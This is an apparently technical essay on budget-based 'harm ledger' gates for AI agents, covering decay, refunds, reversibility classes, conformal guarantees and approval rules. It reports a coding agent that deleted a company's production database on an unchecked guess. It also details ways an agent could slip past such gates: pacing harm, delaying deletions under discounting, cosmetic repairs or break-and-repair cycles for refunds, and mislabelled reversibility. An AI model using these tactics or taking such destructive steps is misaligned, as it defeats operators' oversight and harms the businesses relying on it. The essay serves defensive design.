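
The designer also has to choose between decay per step and decay per minute. If the balance decays with each step, an agent can lower it by taking harmless steps. With a decay factor of 0.5, four such steps reduce a balance of 0.48 to 0.03. Decay per minute prevents this, but the agent can still lower the balance by waiting.

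### What decay lets through

Suppose every step has the same charge c. The balance goes from c to c + fc, then to c + fc + f²c, and so on. It levels off where decay removes as much as each step adds, so that b = fb + c, which gives

b = c/(1 − f).

With a decay factor of 0.5 and a budget of 0.5, an agent charged 0.24 at every step has a balance that levels off at 0.24/0.5 = 0.48, so the gate never stops it. After 100 steps the charges total 24, which is 48 times the budget. Run A's balance levels off at 0.16, although its ten emails do a total of 0.80 in harm.

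In general, the gate never stops a constant charge of (1 − f) times the budget or less. Slower decay makes this blind spot smaller:

| Decay factor | Largest constant charge that never stops the run | Total after 100 such steps | Run A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 25 | All ten emails go out |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 5 | Stops before the tenth email |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.5 | Stops before the seventh email |

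Varying the charges gains an attacker very little. Each charge equals bₜ − f × bₜ₋₁, so n charges add up to

bₙ + (1 − f)(b₁ + … + bₙ₋₁).

No balance can exceed the budget B, so the total is at most B + (1 − f)(n − 1)B. For 100 steps with a factor of 0.5, that is 25.25, slightly more than the 25 reached with constant charges. A decaying ledger therefore limits the rate of harm but lets the total keep growing with the number of steps, so it is suitable for server load but not for stolen money.

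Windows and resets both let an agent keep doing harm indefinitely if the harm is spread out. With a budget of 0.5 and a ten-step window, an agent can take steps with a charge of 0.05 forever. A reset every ten steps allows the same long-run total, and also allows a charge of 0.5 in the last step of one period and another 0.5 in the first step of the next. A window would block the second charge. Spreading harm out to stay within such limits is called pacing, and it worked against periodic resets in Mohammadi's simulation.

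### Apple's daily privacy budget

Apple's collection of usage data is a real case of a budget that refills. Apple uses local differential privacy, in which a device adds random noise to each record before sending it. As with the database queries discussed earlier, the sum of the ε values is an upper bound on the total privacy loss. Francis writes in *differential privacy at the end of the rainbow* that theoreticians generally consider an ε below 1 probably acceptable.

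In *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017), Tang, Korolova and colleagues examined the code on Macs. The device kept a balance for each kind of data, lowered it by one for every record it sent, and topped it up every day. The settings allowed a daily ε of 4 for new words, 10 for links into apps, 1 for emoji and 1 for search hints, for a total of 16. The real daily maximum was 6 on Macs, where the app-link feature didn't seem to be active yet, and 14 on iPhones.

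Unused budget carried over from day to day. In one example, a user types no emoji for 20 days and then types two emoji in each of ten languages. The device sends ten records that day and ten the next, so the loss is 10 on each day instead of the usual 1. There was no lifetime cap, so a loss of 16 per day could add up to 5,840 over a year.

Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, illustrated an ε of 14 in Wired with an example. Suppose a phone reports every day whether its owner has a one-in-a-million medical condition. After one report, an analyst could be about 50% certain that the owner has it, and after two, practically certain. One report can multiply the odds by up to e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, which makes one-in-a-million odds roughly even. 9to5Mac reported that McSherry called 14 per day "relatively pointless" as a safeguard.

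Apple objected that the study had simply added the ε values for different kinds of data, as if somebody could piece the records together, according to iPhone in Canada's *Apple’s ‘Differential Privacy’ Still Collects Too Much Specific Data*. Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview* says that the records carry no identifiers and that Apple doesn't store IP addresses. If nobody can tell which records come from the same person, the privacy losses don't build up in the same way.

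Gadotti, Annamalai and colleagues (2023), in *Pool Inference Attacks on Local Differential Privacy*, reply that this requires users to trust Apple, when local differential privacy is meant to protect people from a collector they don't trust. They also tested how much a series of one user's noisy records reveals. Their attack sorts items into groups, such as emoji by skin tone or news sites by political leaning, and estimates which group the user chooses most often. With Apple's settings and enough records, it did much better than guessing, especially for users with strong preferences. The attack assumes that someone can link a user's records, so it measures the protection from noise alone. By that measure, the user's privacy loss keeps growing from day to day, and the daily reset conceals this.

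Apple has since published its settings, which answers part of the criticism, but the limits are still daily and the overview gives no lifetime total. In *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, Ted converts the settings into an ε per user per day: 16 for word suggestions, 4 for emoji, 8 for search hints, 2 for health data types, and 8 and 16 for two budgets in the Safari browser. These add up to 54, more than the 16 that Tang and colleagues criticised, although they cover more features. In a 2025 post about Apple Intelligence, Apple describes polling randomly chosen devices and receiving noisy answers, but gives neither an ε nor a total.

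A user's old emoji records are just as revealing the next day, so the daily top-up lets data collection continue without lowering the risk from those records. Deleting them does lower the risk, because nobody can combine a deleted record with a new one. One version of the overview says Apple keeps the data for up to 18 months, and another says three months. If the deletion is complete, it works like a sliding window in which old records stop counting because they no longer exist, but users again have to trust Apple to delete them.

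Periodic budgets are common elsewhere. Ted's list includes an ε of 0.72 per user per day for Wikipedia page views and 34.9 per user per month for each analyst who queries a LinkedIn service. Google instead claimed a lifetime ε limit of 8 to 9 for its Chrome browser, according to iPhone in Canada.

Even within one period, the guarantee depends on who shares the budget. Cidon, Geambasu and colleagues (2025) analysed a planned web standard for measuring advertising, which gives each company its own budget. They prove that separate budgets don't give users the promised protection if one company's queries can depend on the results of another's. The guarantee does hold for a single budget per device and period.

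### Discounting shrinks later harm

Reinforcement learning often uses a factor that looks like decay but works in the opposite direction. A discounted cost is

c₁ + f × c₂ + f² × c₃ + …,

so later harms count for less. In a decaying ledger, the newest harm counts in full and older harms count for less.

Suppose the database deletion in run B is the tenth step and the discount factor is 0.9. The deletion's discounted harm is 0.9⁹ × 0.80 = 0.31, which is within a budget of 0.5. If the deletion came first, it would count as 0.80. An agent trained under this limit can therefore learn to postpone the deletion. A decaying ledger adds the full 0.80 whenever the deletion happens, so a gate that uses it stops the deletion at any point in the run.

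Discounting can also miss constant charges, because a charge of c at every step forever has a discounted total of only c/(1 − f). Yu and colleagues, who study agents that run indefinitely, note that a limit on discounted cost need not enforce the same limit on the long-run average. For example, suppose an agent does nothing for 500 steps and then does harm of 1 at every step after that. With a discount factor f of 0.99, the discounted total is about 0.66, compared with 100 if the harm had begun at once. The long-run average is 1 in both cases.

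Discounting harm by a factor of f per step is correct if the run has a 1 − f chance of ending by itself after each step. The chance that the run reaches a later step then shrinks by the same factor, so the discounted sum is the expected total harm. Otherwise there is little reason to count a leak on Friday as less harmful than the same leak on Monday.

### Limits at the end and limits at every moment

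Refunds raise a different problem because they can bring a balance back within budget after the agent has exceeded it. Suppose an agent publishes a customer file by mistake, for a charge of 0.60, and takes it down an hour later. An auditor finds that few people saw it and grants a refund of 0.40. The final balance of 0.20 is within a budget of 0.50, but the agent was over budget until the refund. A gate that enforces the limit at every step would have blocked the publication.

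McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call the stricter requirement an anytime constraint. It requires, with probability 1, that

c₁ + … + cₖ ≤ B for every step k.

Their example is a car whose fuel use is the cost and whose tank capacity is the budget. Refuelling is a negative cost, like a refund. A car that starts with a full 50-litre tank can use 30 litres, refuel 30 and use another 30. If it needs 60 litres to reach the same refuelling stop, it runs out on the way, even though net fuel use over either route would be 30 litres.

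McMahan and Zhu prove that agents trained to keep their expected cost within a limit can break an anytime constraint by any amount. Training with a smaller budget doesn't solve this, because the agent may then give up almost all of its reward. Suppose the budget is 1, the first step costs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the second step offers a large reward at a cost of 1. An agent that tracks its balance can take the reward in the half of runs where the first step cost 0, but an agent that doesn't must always decline it to be sure of staying within the budget.

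Their solution is to show the agent its balance, as Sauté RL does, and remove every action whose greatest possible harm would exceed the remaining budget. An action within the budget can still commit the agent to later harm that exceeds it, for example by taking a website offline. This can't happen if the agent always has an action available that adds no harm.

Finding the best plan under an anytime constraint is hard in general because it includes the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit. In McMahan and Zhu's tests, an exact method took about a minute to plan 15 steps. Rounding the costs to coarser units let them plan 100 steps in about two seconds, but the resulting plan could slightly exceed the budget. An operator who can't accept any excess can plan with a slightly smaller budget, but the agent may then earn less.

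A harm ledger should not let refunds push the balance below zero. In the training method by Yu and colleagues, the account of violations can become negative, and the agent then receives no penalty until it has used up the surplus. This makes sense for average power consumption, where a quiet hour offsets a busy one. In a harm ledger, it would let an agent save up credit for good deeds. With a balance of −0.40, even the deletion in run B would fit a budget of 0.5.

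### How credit for repair breaks the statistical guarantee

The standard conformal proof assumes that the balance never falls, so it doesn't cover a ledger that gives refunds. With such a ledger, the guarantee can fail badly. Suppose an agent updates 100 database tables in order of increasing risk, and each of 100 thresholds stops it at a different table. Each update has an independent 20% chance of breaking its table, and the agent repairs a broken table right away if it can continue. The ledger gives full credit for repairs, so its balance is 1 if the run ends with a broken table and 0 otherwise. Each threshold therefore has a true harm rate of 20%. If the target is 5%, the operator should reject all 100 thresholds and use a lower one that blocks everything.

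With 19 past runs, the standard method accepts a threshold only if none of the 19 ends with a broken table. For any one threshold, the chance of this is 0.8¹⁹, or 1.4%. But the method tries 100 thresholds, and the chance that at least one passes by luck is

1 − (1 − 0.0144)¹⁰⁰ = 77%.

The new run then has a 20% chance of harm, so the overall rate is about 15%, three times the target. If the balance could never fall, a high threshold could appear safe only if every lower one did too, so trying more thresholds would not make an unsafe one more likely to appear safe by chance.

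More data fixes this case. With 99 past runs, a threshold passes if at most 4 runs end in harm, and the chance that any of the 100 thresholds passes is about 1 in 2,000.

Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, analyse a counterexample of this kind and prove a general limit. Suppose runs are independent, losses lie between 0 and 1, and the most cautious threshold meets the target on average. With n past runs and m thresholds, the expected loss is then at most the target plus

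√(ln(2m)/(2n)) + 1/(2√(2n ln(2m))).

For 100 thresholds, this extra term is:

| Past runs | Possible excess over the target |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.6 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 1.8 |
| 100,000 | 0.6 |

To guarantee 5% with 10,000 runs, the operator would subtract the excess in advance and aim for 3.2%. With fewer than about 1,270 runs, the excess is larger than 5%, so no target can guarantee 5%, whereas a ledger that never falls needs only 19 runs for a 5% target. Doubling the number of thresholds barely changes these figures. Aldirawi and colleagues prove that the standard method can't avoid an excess of roughly this size in the worst case.

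Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, gives a more general explanation by splitting the original proof into two steps. A loss that moves in only one direction makes the choice of threshold stable, and that stability makes the guarantee hold. The choice is stable if leaving one run out of the data hardly changes the average loss at the chosen threshold. If the change is at most β, an operator can aim for the target minus β and keep the original guarantee. For the standard method with a ledger that never falls, β is zero.

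For arbitrary losses, his correction also shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of runs. For losses that change smoothly with the threshold, it can shrink much faster, as one over the number of runs. But the faster rate probably doesn't apply to a harm ledger, because a small change in the threshold can let one more step through and make the balance jump.

### Exploiting refunds, and keeping two accounts

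An agent can earn a refund for a cosmetic repair. It might restore a folder with the right file names but empty files, or ask an outsider to delete a leaked document and record the request as a repair. The refund should therefore depend on measuring the harm again with evidence the agent can't write.

An agent can also do damage to get credit for fixing it. Suppose breaking a file adds 0.25 to the balance, but a separate formula refunds 0.30 for repairing it. Each round of breaking and repairing lowers the balance by 0.05, so an agent with a balance of 0.20 can clear it in four rounds. To prevent this, the total refund for a harm should never exceed the charge recorded for it.

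Even exact refunds leave a gap. An agent could delete and restore the same folder all day, with the balance moving between 0 and 0.3, while the people who need the folder keep losing access to it. The remedy is to keep two accounts:

- Harm ever done: eₜ = eₜ₋₁ + cₜ.
- Harm still present: pₜ = pₜ₋₁ + cₜ − rₜ.

Charges here are never negative, and each account has its own budget. A step runs only if it fits within both budgets. With a budget of 1.0 for harm ever done and 0.5 for harm still present, the agent can delete and restore the folder three times. A fourth deletion would raise the harm ever done from 0.9 to 1.2, so the gate blocks it. Chen's runtime replaces negative charges with zero, so in effect it tracks only harm ever done. Also tracking harm still present gives the agent a reason to repair damage, because repairs free up budget for later work. Decay should apply only to the account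 of harm still present, and only for harm that heals by itself.

A long-running agent will eventually reach any fixed limit on the total harm it has ever done. The operator can then approve a higher limit, which puts the decision to accept more harm on record. Repairs that do no new harm should not count toward the total, so that an agent at its limit can still make them.

Keeping two accounts also avoids the statistical problem. An operator can choose the gate's threshold using only harm ever done, which never falls, so the standard guarantee applies without a correction. A second limit, on harm still present, doesn't weaken that guarantee if reaching it stops the run, because it can only end a run earlier.

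## Steps that cannot be undone

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, in about nine seconds. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a mismatched credential and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The volume held the production database and its backups.

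Reports differ on what PocketOS got back. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* doesn't mention a recovery, Techzine says PocketOS could not fully recover recent months' data, and Tom's Hardware says Railway restored the data, apparently in full. The evidence favors a full recovery. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway employee Abdelwahab writes that the customer is back "with all their data". Railway has an interest in saying so, but PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, who had publicly blamed Railway, also said it restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive stepping in. Techzine's version fits what Crane knew at first, when the newest backup he could find was months old.

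PocketOS got its data back from an offsite backup that Railway keeps for disasters such as a data centre failure. Even so, the disruption lasted about 30 hours, and some rental firms had no record of the people arriving to collect cars.

In May, another Railway customer, docrocket-mad, asked for the same kind of rescue after a database command wiped a business's bookings and financial records (*accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*). Railway replied that it could not help. Its safeguards cover the deletion of a whole volume, but the command had deleted only the data inside one.

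Whether an error can be undone also depends on how soon someone notices it. According to Railway's *Backups*, scheduled daily backups are kept for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 days and monthly ones for 89 days, so if nobody notices an error for three months, every scheduled backup made before it will have expired. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but the programming interface that the agent used deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that interface too.

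### Degrees of reversibility

A gate that asks only whether a step is reversible would have struggled with the PocketOS deletion. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' tool calls into five classes instead:

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing to recover | Reading a database | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Committing a code change | Act, then notify |
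| R2, compensable | A further action fixes it at a known, limited cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or use an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab with a draft in it | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or compensate for it | Sending private data to an outsider | Only with explicit approval |

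A step is R1 only if there is a full record of the earlier state, the agent already has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The PocketOS deletion fails the second condition because only Railway could restore the data. It looked like R4 on the first day but turned out to be R3.

Whether a step can be undone can also depend on other steps. A company can restore a deleted database from a backup, or replace a deleted backup by copying the database, but if it deletes both, the data is gone. The harm is superadditive, as with the encrypted file and its password, so a fixed label for each tool would not capture it.

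*Revisable by Design* (2026) counts an action as irreversible if no compensation exists or if compensating for it would be too burdensome. *POLAR* (2026) gives each action a graded reversibility score and works out the sequence of recovery steps so that a human can inspect it before approving the action.

Undoing a step can itself cause harm. In tests by Waghmare and Sufi, an agent edited a text file, a colleague edited it afterwards, and the system then undid the agent's edit. Restoring the earlier copy of the whole file erased the colleague's work in all eight tests. A method that merged the versions kept the colleague's work when the two edits were in different paragraphs, and left the file unchanged when they were on the same line. A gate should therefore add the expected harm of a restoration to the total, as it would for any other step. That harm will tend to rise as people build on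 the changed state.

### Charging more for irreversible steps

The least restrictive treatment is to let irreversible steps run but charge more for them. The usual starting point is the residual loss, as in Mohammadi's ledger. Suppose losing a database for good does harm of 0.80, and losing it for a day does 0.10. If the gate puts the chance of permanent loss at 10%, the expected charge is

0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.17.

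With a budget of 0.5 and none of it used so far, the gate allows the deletion. It would block the deletion only if its estimated chance of permanent loss were above 57%.

Economists have an argument for a larger penalty than this. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, published it in 1974. Fisher (1997) gives a simple version in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. A planner can develop a piece of land now or wait, and development is permanent. By the next period, the planner will know whether development is good or bad.

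Say that acting now yields 4 at once, and then either +20 or −18 with equal odds. It is worth

4 + 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 18 = 5.

An ordinary cost-benefit test would approve this. A planner who waits gives up the 4, but can then act only if the result will be +20:

0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10.

Waiting is worth twice as much, even though acting now is worthwhile on average.

A planner who ignored the chance to learn would value waiting at only 1, the average of +20 and −18. Learning therefore adds 9. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) describes this amount as a shadow tax on acting now. With the tax, acting now is worth 5 − 9 = −4, which is less than 1, so the planner waits.

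The tax of 9 is also the average loss from the bad outcome, 0.5 × 18, with nothing deducted for the good outcome. The two are equal whenever acting later without new information would still produce a gain on average. This is another reason to follow Richens and colleagues and not let possible benefits cancel possible harms in a ledger.

According to OECD's *Quasi-option value*, the argument needs uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. Changing the example shows how much each matters:

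- If the planner could undo a bad development next period at a cost of k, acting now would be worth 14 − k/2. This beats waiting if k is less than 8.
- If the chance of the bad outcome were below 22%, acting now would be better.
- If waiting taught the planner nothing, it would be worth only 1, and acting now would again be better.
- If acting now yielded 12 immediately instead of 4, it would be worth 13, so the planner should act despite the irreversibility.

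For an agent, waiting often means pausing for a quick check. The PocketOS agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A lookup could have settled the question with almost no effort, so the penalty for deleting without checking should have been large. Fisher and Hanemann accept that the case for some action gets stronger when acting is the only way to get the information. An agent can then try the step on a copy or a single record.

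Adding the same extra penalty to every irreversible step is therefore crude, because the right amount depends on what the agent could still find out. The extra penalty may also matter less than getting the basic penalty right. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which the value of waiting justified more conservation but influenced the decision much less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth.

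A finite charge also allows an irreversible step when the balance is low enough. If a deletion has a charge of 0.40 and a surcharge raises it to 0.48, the gate allows the deletion at the start of a run and blocks it once the balance is above 0.02, so an agent can get around the block by deleting first.

### A separate account that never falls

Another approach is to record permanent loss in a separate account, with a smaller budget and no decay or refunds. This account includes only loss that no repair can remove, while the account of harm ever done also includes damage that somebody has repaired. In the database example, the expected permanent loss is 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.07. With a budget of 0.1 for permanent loss, the gate allows one such deletion and blocks the next, regardless of any good work or repair.

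The simplest way to record irreversible harm is a flag that turns on at the first irreversible step. The flag ignores severity, so an agent trained with it has no reason to choose a minor irreversible action over a major one. Krakovna and colleagues instead measure how much less easily the agent can reach each possible state, averaged over all states. An action that cuts off 1 of 100 equally reachable states gets a penalty of 0.01, and one that cuts off 50 gets a penalty of 0.5. For a harm ledger, the states would also need weights, since losing a customer database matters more than losing a temporary file.

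#### Forecasting a permanent state

A flag that never turns off is an absorbing state, which is a state that a process cannot leave. Dhodapkar and Pishori use one in SafetyDrift to predict violations. Their monitor tracks the data touched (five levels), the tools used (four) and reversibility (three), and twelve rules sort the 60 combinations into five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. Violated is the absorbing state because a leak cannot be undone.

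They then model each run as a Markov chain, in which the chance of moving to each level depends only on the current one. These are the chances for the next step, estimated from 285 training runs:

| Current level | Safe | Mild | Elevated | Critical | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 54% | 32% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Mild | 0% | 74% | 13% | 0% | 13% |
| Elevated | 0% | 0% | 81% | 12% | 7% |
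| Critical | 0% | 0% | 0% | 93% | 7% |
| Violated | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

An agent at the critical level has a 93% chance of avoiding a violation at each step, so its chance of a violation within five steps is 1 − 0.93⁵, or about 30%. For an agent starting at the mild level, the five-step chance is 46%. The mild level looks riskier because the table mixes different kinds of task, and the mild level occurs mostly in the riskiest kind.

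Dhodapkar and Pishori therefore fitted a separate chain for each kind. They had recorded 357 runs on 40 simulated tasks, ten of each kind, with Claude Sonnet as the agent:

| Kind of task | Runs | Runs with a violation | Chance of a violation within five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 85% from mild, 97% from elevated |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 56% to 67% |
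| System administration | 90 | 4 | Below 5% |
| Debugging code | 67 | 2 | Below 5% |

The monitor raises an alarm when the forecast passes a threshold, on average 3.7 steps before the violations it catches. In 72 test runs, it caught 36 of 38 violations (94.7%) and raised false alarms in 4 of the 34 safe runs.

A much simpler rule would probably have scored the same. The test runs had the same mix of tasks and violations as the whole set, which implies 20 communication runs, all with violations, and 20 data-handling runs, 16 of them with violations. A rule that flagged all 40 of these runs, whatever the agent did, would also catch 36 violations and wrongly flag 4 safe runs. The result therefore shows that the kind of task predicts violations in this data, but not that tracking the agent's risk level improves the prediction.

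#### Does every agent eventually violate safety?

Dhodapkar and Pishori also conclude that every agent will violate safety if it runs unsupervised for long enough. In their model, an agent at the critical level has a 99.9% chance of a violation within 100 steps, and the chance keeps rising towards 100% with more steps.

But this follows from how they built the model. "Violated" is the only state that an agent can't leave, and every other level has some chance of leading to it. They attribute the result to entries that never fall, but such entries can also stay the same forever. The model has no state for finishing the task safely, although 171 of the 357 runs ended without a violation. If an agent at the critical level had a 7% chance of a violation at each step and a 14% chance of finishing, it would violate safety in only a third of runs, even with no limit on steps. Dhodapkar and Pishori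 acknowledge that real agents finish and stop, and that the forecast for a limited number of steps is more useful.

The model also records irreversible steps poorly. The entries for data and tools keep the highest level so far, but each new step overwrites the entry for reversibility. If an agent permanently deletes a file and then reads a public page, the entry returns to fully reversible. After a leak, a later step would similarly lower the state from violated to critical if the model did not make the violated state permanent.

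Keeping the worst value so far would cause a different error. If an agent sent a harmless email and later read a private file, the rules would record a violation because the email can't be undone, even though nothing private got out. A ledger needs to track both whether the current step is reversible and how much permanent loss has built up.

The rules also require sensitive data, a network tool and an irreversible step for a violation. An agent that destroys a database with a local command, without having used the network, is never rated above critical. The most harmful step in run B might therefore not count as a violation.

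### A ban without approval

The strictest treatment is to forbid a class of steps unless a human approves each one. Nagaraj and Lee prove a theorem that seems to require something like this. Their model has three protections. Review catches harmful actions, repair limits the damage, and prevention makes some share of catastrophic actions impossible. They assume that:

- Harm is a sum of separate harms, and each protection reduces them by a known proportion.
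- Enough review or repair can bring recoverable harm as close to zero as the operator likes.
- Only prevention reduces catastrophic harm, and every catastrophe costs at least θ.
- The operator limits the expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst share s of runs, under the worst of a finite list of attack scenarios.

If the chance of a catastrophe in that scenario is p, then without prevention the expected shortfall is at least

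θ × min(1, p/s),

however much review and repair the operator pays for. The proof is short. The total loss is at least the catastrophic loss, and by assumption, review and repair don't change the catastrophic loss. If p is less than s, catastrophes make up a share p/s of the worst runs, and each costs at least θ.

In the illustration, θ is $50,000, p is about 0.59% and s is 1%. Catastrophes then make up about 59% of the worst runs, so the expected shortfall is at least about $29,500, against a limit of $2,500. In simulation it was about $148,000, because most catastrophes cost more than the $50,000 minimum. The cheapest combination of protections that met all the limits made 99% of the catastrophic actions impossible.

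The conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption that review can't stop a catastrophic action. Nagaraj and Lee say that if review stops some share of these actions, the bound shrinks by the same share. With a starting bound of $148,000, review would have to stop at least 98.3% of them to meet the limit. A reviewer who missed one in twenty would leave an expected shortfall of $7,400.

They also argue that if catastrophes are instantaneous and occur at a rate Λ that monitoring can't change, the chance of at least one by time T is 1 − e^(−ΛT). At a rate of 1% per day, this is 63% after 100 days, however many monitors the operator adds. They count a mandatory delay or confirmation step as prevention rather than monitoring, because it changes what the agent can do.

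This makes the theorem a weaker objection to harm ledgers than it may seem. A gate checks each step before it runs, so it can stop a catastrophe it detects. The theorem is a strong argument against relying on monitors that react afterwards. It also shows why even a good gate may not be enough at scale. In the simulation, review alone left a 0.066% chance of a catastrophe per run, or about 660 catastrophes a year for a service that would do a million runs a year. For the worst actions, removing the agent's permission is safer than relying on a gate or a person to review each case.

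#### How often a ban interrupts work

Waghmare and Sufi measured the cost of asking for approval by replaying 2,158 recorded runs from two public benchmarks. For 29 of the successful attacks, they could identify the action responsible. They compared three rules:

| When the gate asks for approval | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs | Successful harmless runs with no request, out of 770 | Attack actions held for approval, out of 29 |
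|---|---|---|---|
| Only for high-severity steps | 1,087 | 312 | 9 |
| For every step that isn't a plain read | 1,895 | 118 | 18 |
| By class, with a memory of earlier reads | 1,904 | 119 | 29 |

The rule with a memory treats any step that could send data out as R4 once the agent has read something, unless the destination is on an approved list. It held every attack action but interrupted 85% of the successful harmless runs at least once. The 11 extra attack actions it held all depend on treating a web page visit as a possible way to leak data. When Waghmare and Sufi counted such visits as ordinary reads, the number of attack actions held fell back to 18.

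The replay counts only how often the gate would require a person's approval. It doesn't show whether people would refuse the attacks, or how carefully they would read requests after seeing hundreds of harmless ones. An operator can reduce the burden on reviewers by keeping the banned list short and tracking smaller permanent losses in a separate account.

### False labels

All three treatments depend on knowing which steps are irreversible, so an attacker gains by making an irreversible step look reversible. The attackers in Mohammadi's simulation did this by labelling final transfers as refundable.

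Labels assigned honestly are unreliable too. Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility classes for 536 tools with help from AI, and Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI proposed. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 put the tool in a less reversible class, and 6 put it in a more reversible one. This isn't an independent test, but it suggests that people working on the same project can disagree on about half of such labels.

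Some labels also hold only under certain conditions. The draft labelled committing a code change with the version-control tool Git as restorable. In tests, the documented way to undo a commit restored the files, but if the agent had committed during a merge, the record of the merge was lost.

Hints from a tool's maker are an even weaker basis. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, lets makers mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but it comes with a warning that users should not trust these marks unless they trust the source. Waghmare and Sufi could compare 481 tools. Relying on the marks would have let 20 of them run without the approval required under their draft.

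Their system treats any unknown tool as R4. An operator can move a private file edit to R1 if the system saves a copy first, but the lower class applies only once the system confirms the copy. When they made saving impossible in tests, the gate withheld the edit every time. Requiring a confirmed copy is a good general rule because it relies on an existing backup rather than a claim that the step is reversible. The operator should also test that the backup works and keep it where the agent can't delete it.

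### Too many reversible steps

Steps correctly labeled as reversible can still cause permanent harm when there are too many to undo in time. Suppose an agent wrongly changes 1,000 customer records, and a person needs ten minutes to repair each one by comparing it with a daily backup that is kept for six days. Three people working eight hours a day can repair 864 records before the backup expires. The other 136 errors become permanent, although every change was reversible when the agent made it.

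A ledger can prevent this by treating repair capacity as a budget. Each reversible step reserves the time it would take to undo, and the gate releases that time once someone confirms the change is correct. In the example, the gate would stop the agent after 864 unconfirmed changes.

### When the account fills up

An account that never falls eventually blocks useful work. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible, which implies eight irreversible steps a day for an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day. If each step adds 0.005, a separate budget of 0.1 for these steps runs out in two and a half days. The gate then blocks every later irreversible step, including a routine confirmation email. An attacker could also fill the account on purpose, as in Mohammadi's simulation, in this case with trivial messages.

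If the total left out small permanent harms, an agent could split a large one into steps small enough not to count. It is safer to keep a separate total and limit for each kind of permanent loss, so that sending emails doesn't count toward the limit on deletions.

The operator can also make fewer steps irreversible. Railway's 48-hour delay does this for deletions. Staging also does this, by holding a proposed change until somebody applies it. In *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (danniel-porto, 2026), a customer believed that Railway's own agent had erased a database. Railway replied that the agent had only staged the deletion, which was later discarded and never took effect.

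A delay works only if somebody notices the mistake in time. PocketOS would have noticed within hours, but a company that rarely opens an old archive could easily miss a 48-hour window. An email can also be held in an outbox, but once an outsider has read it, deleting every copy won't make them forget it.
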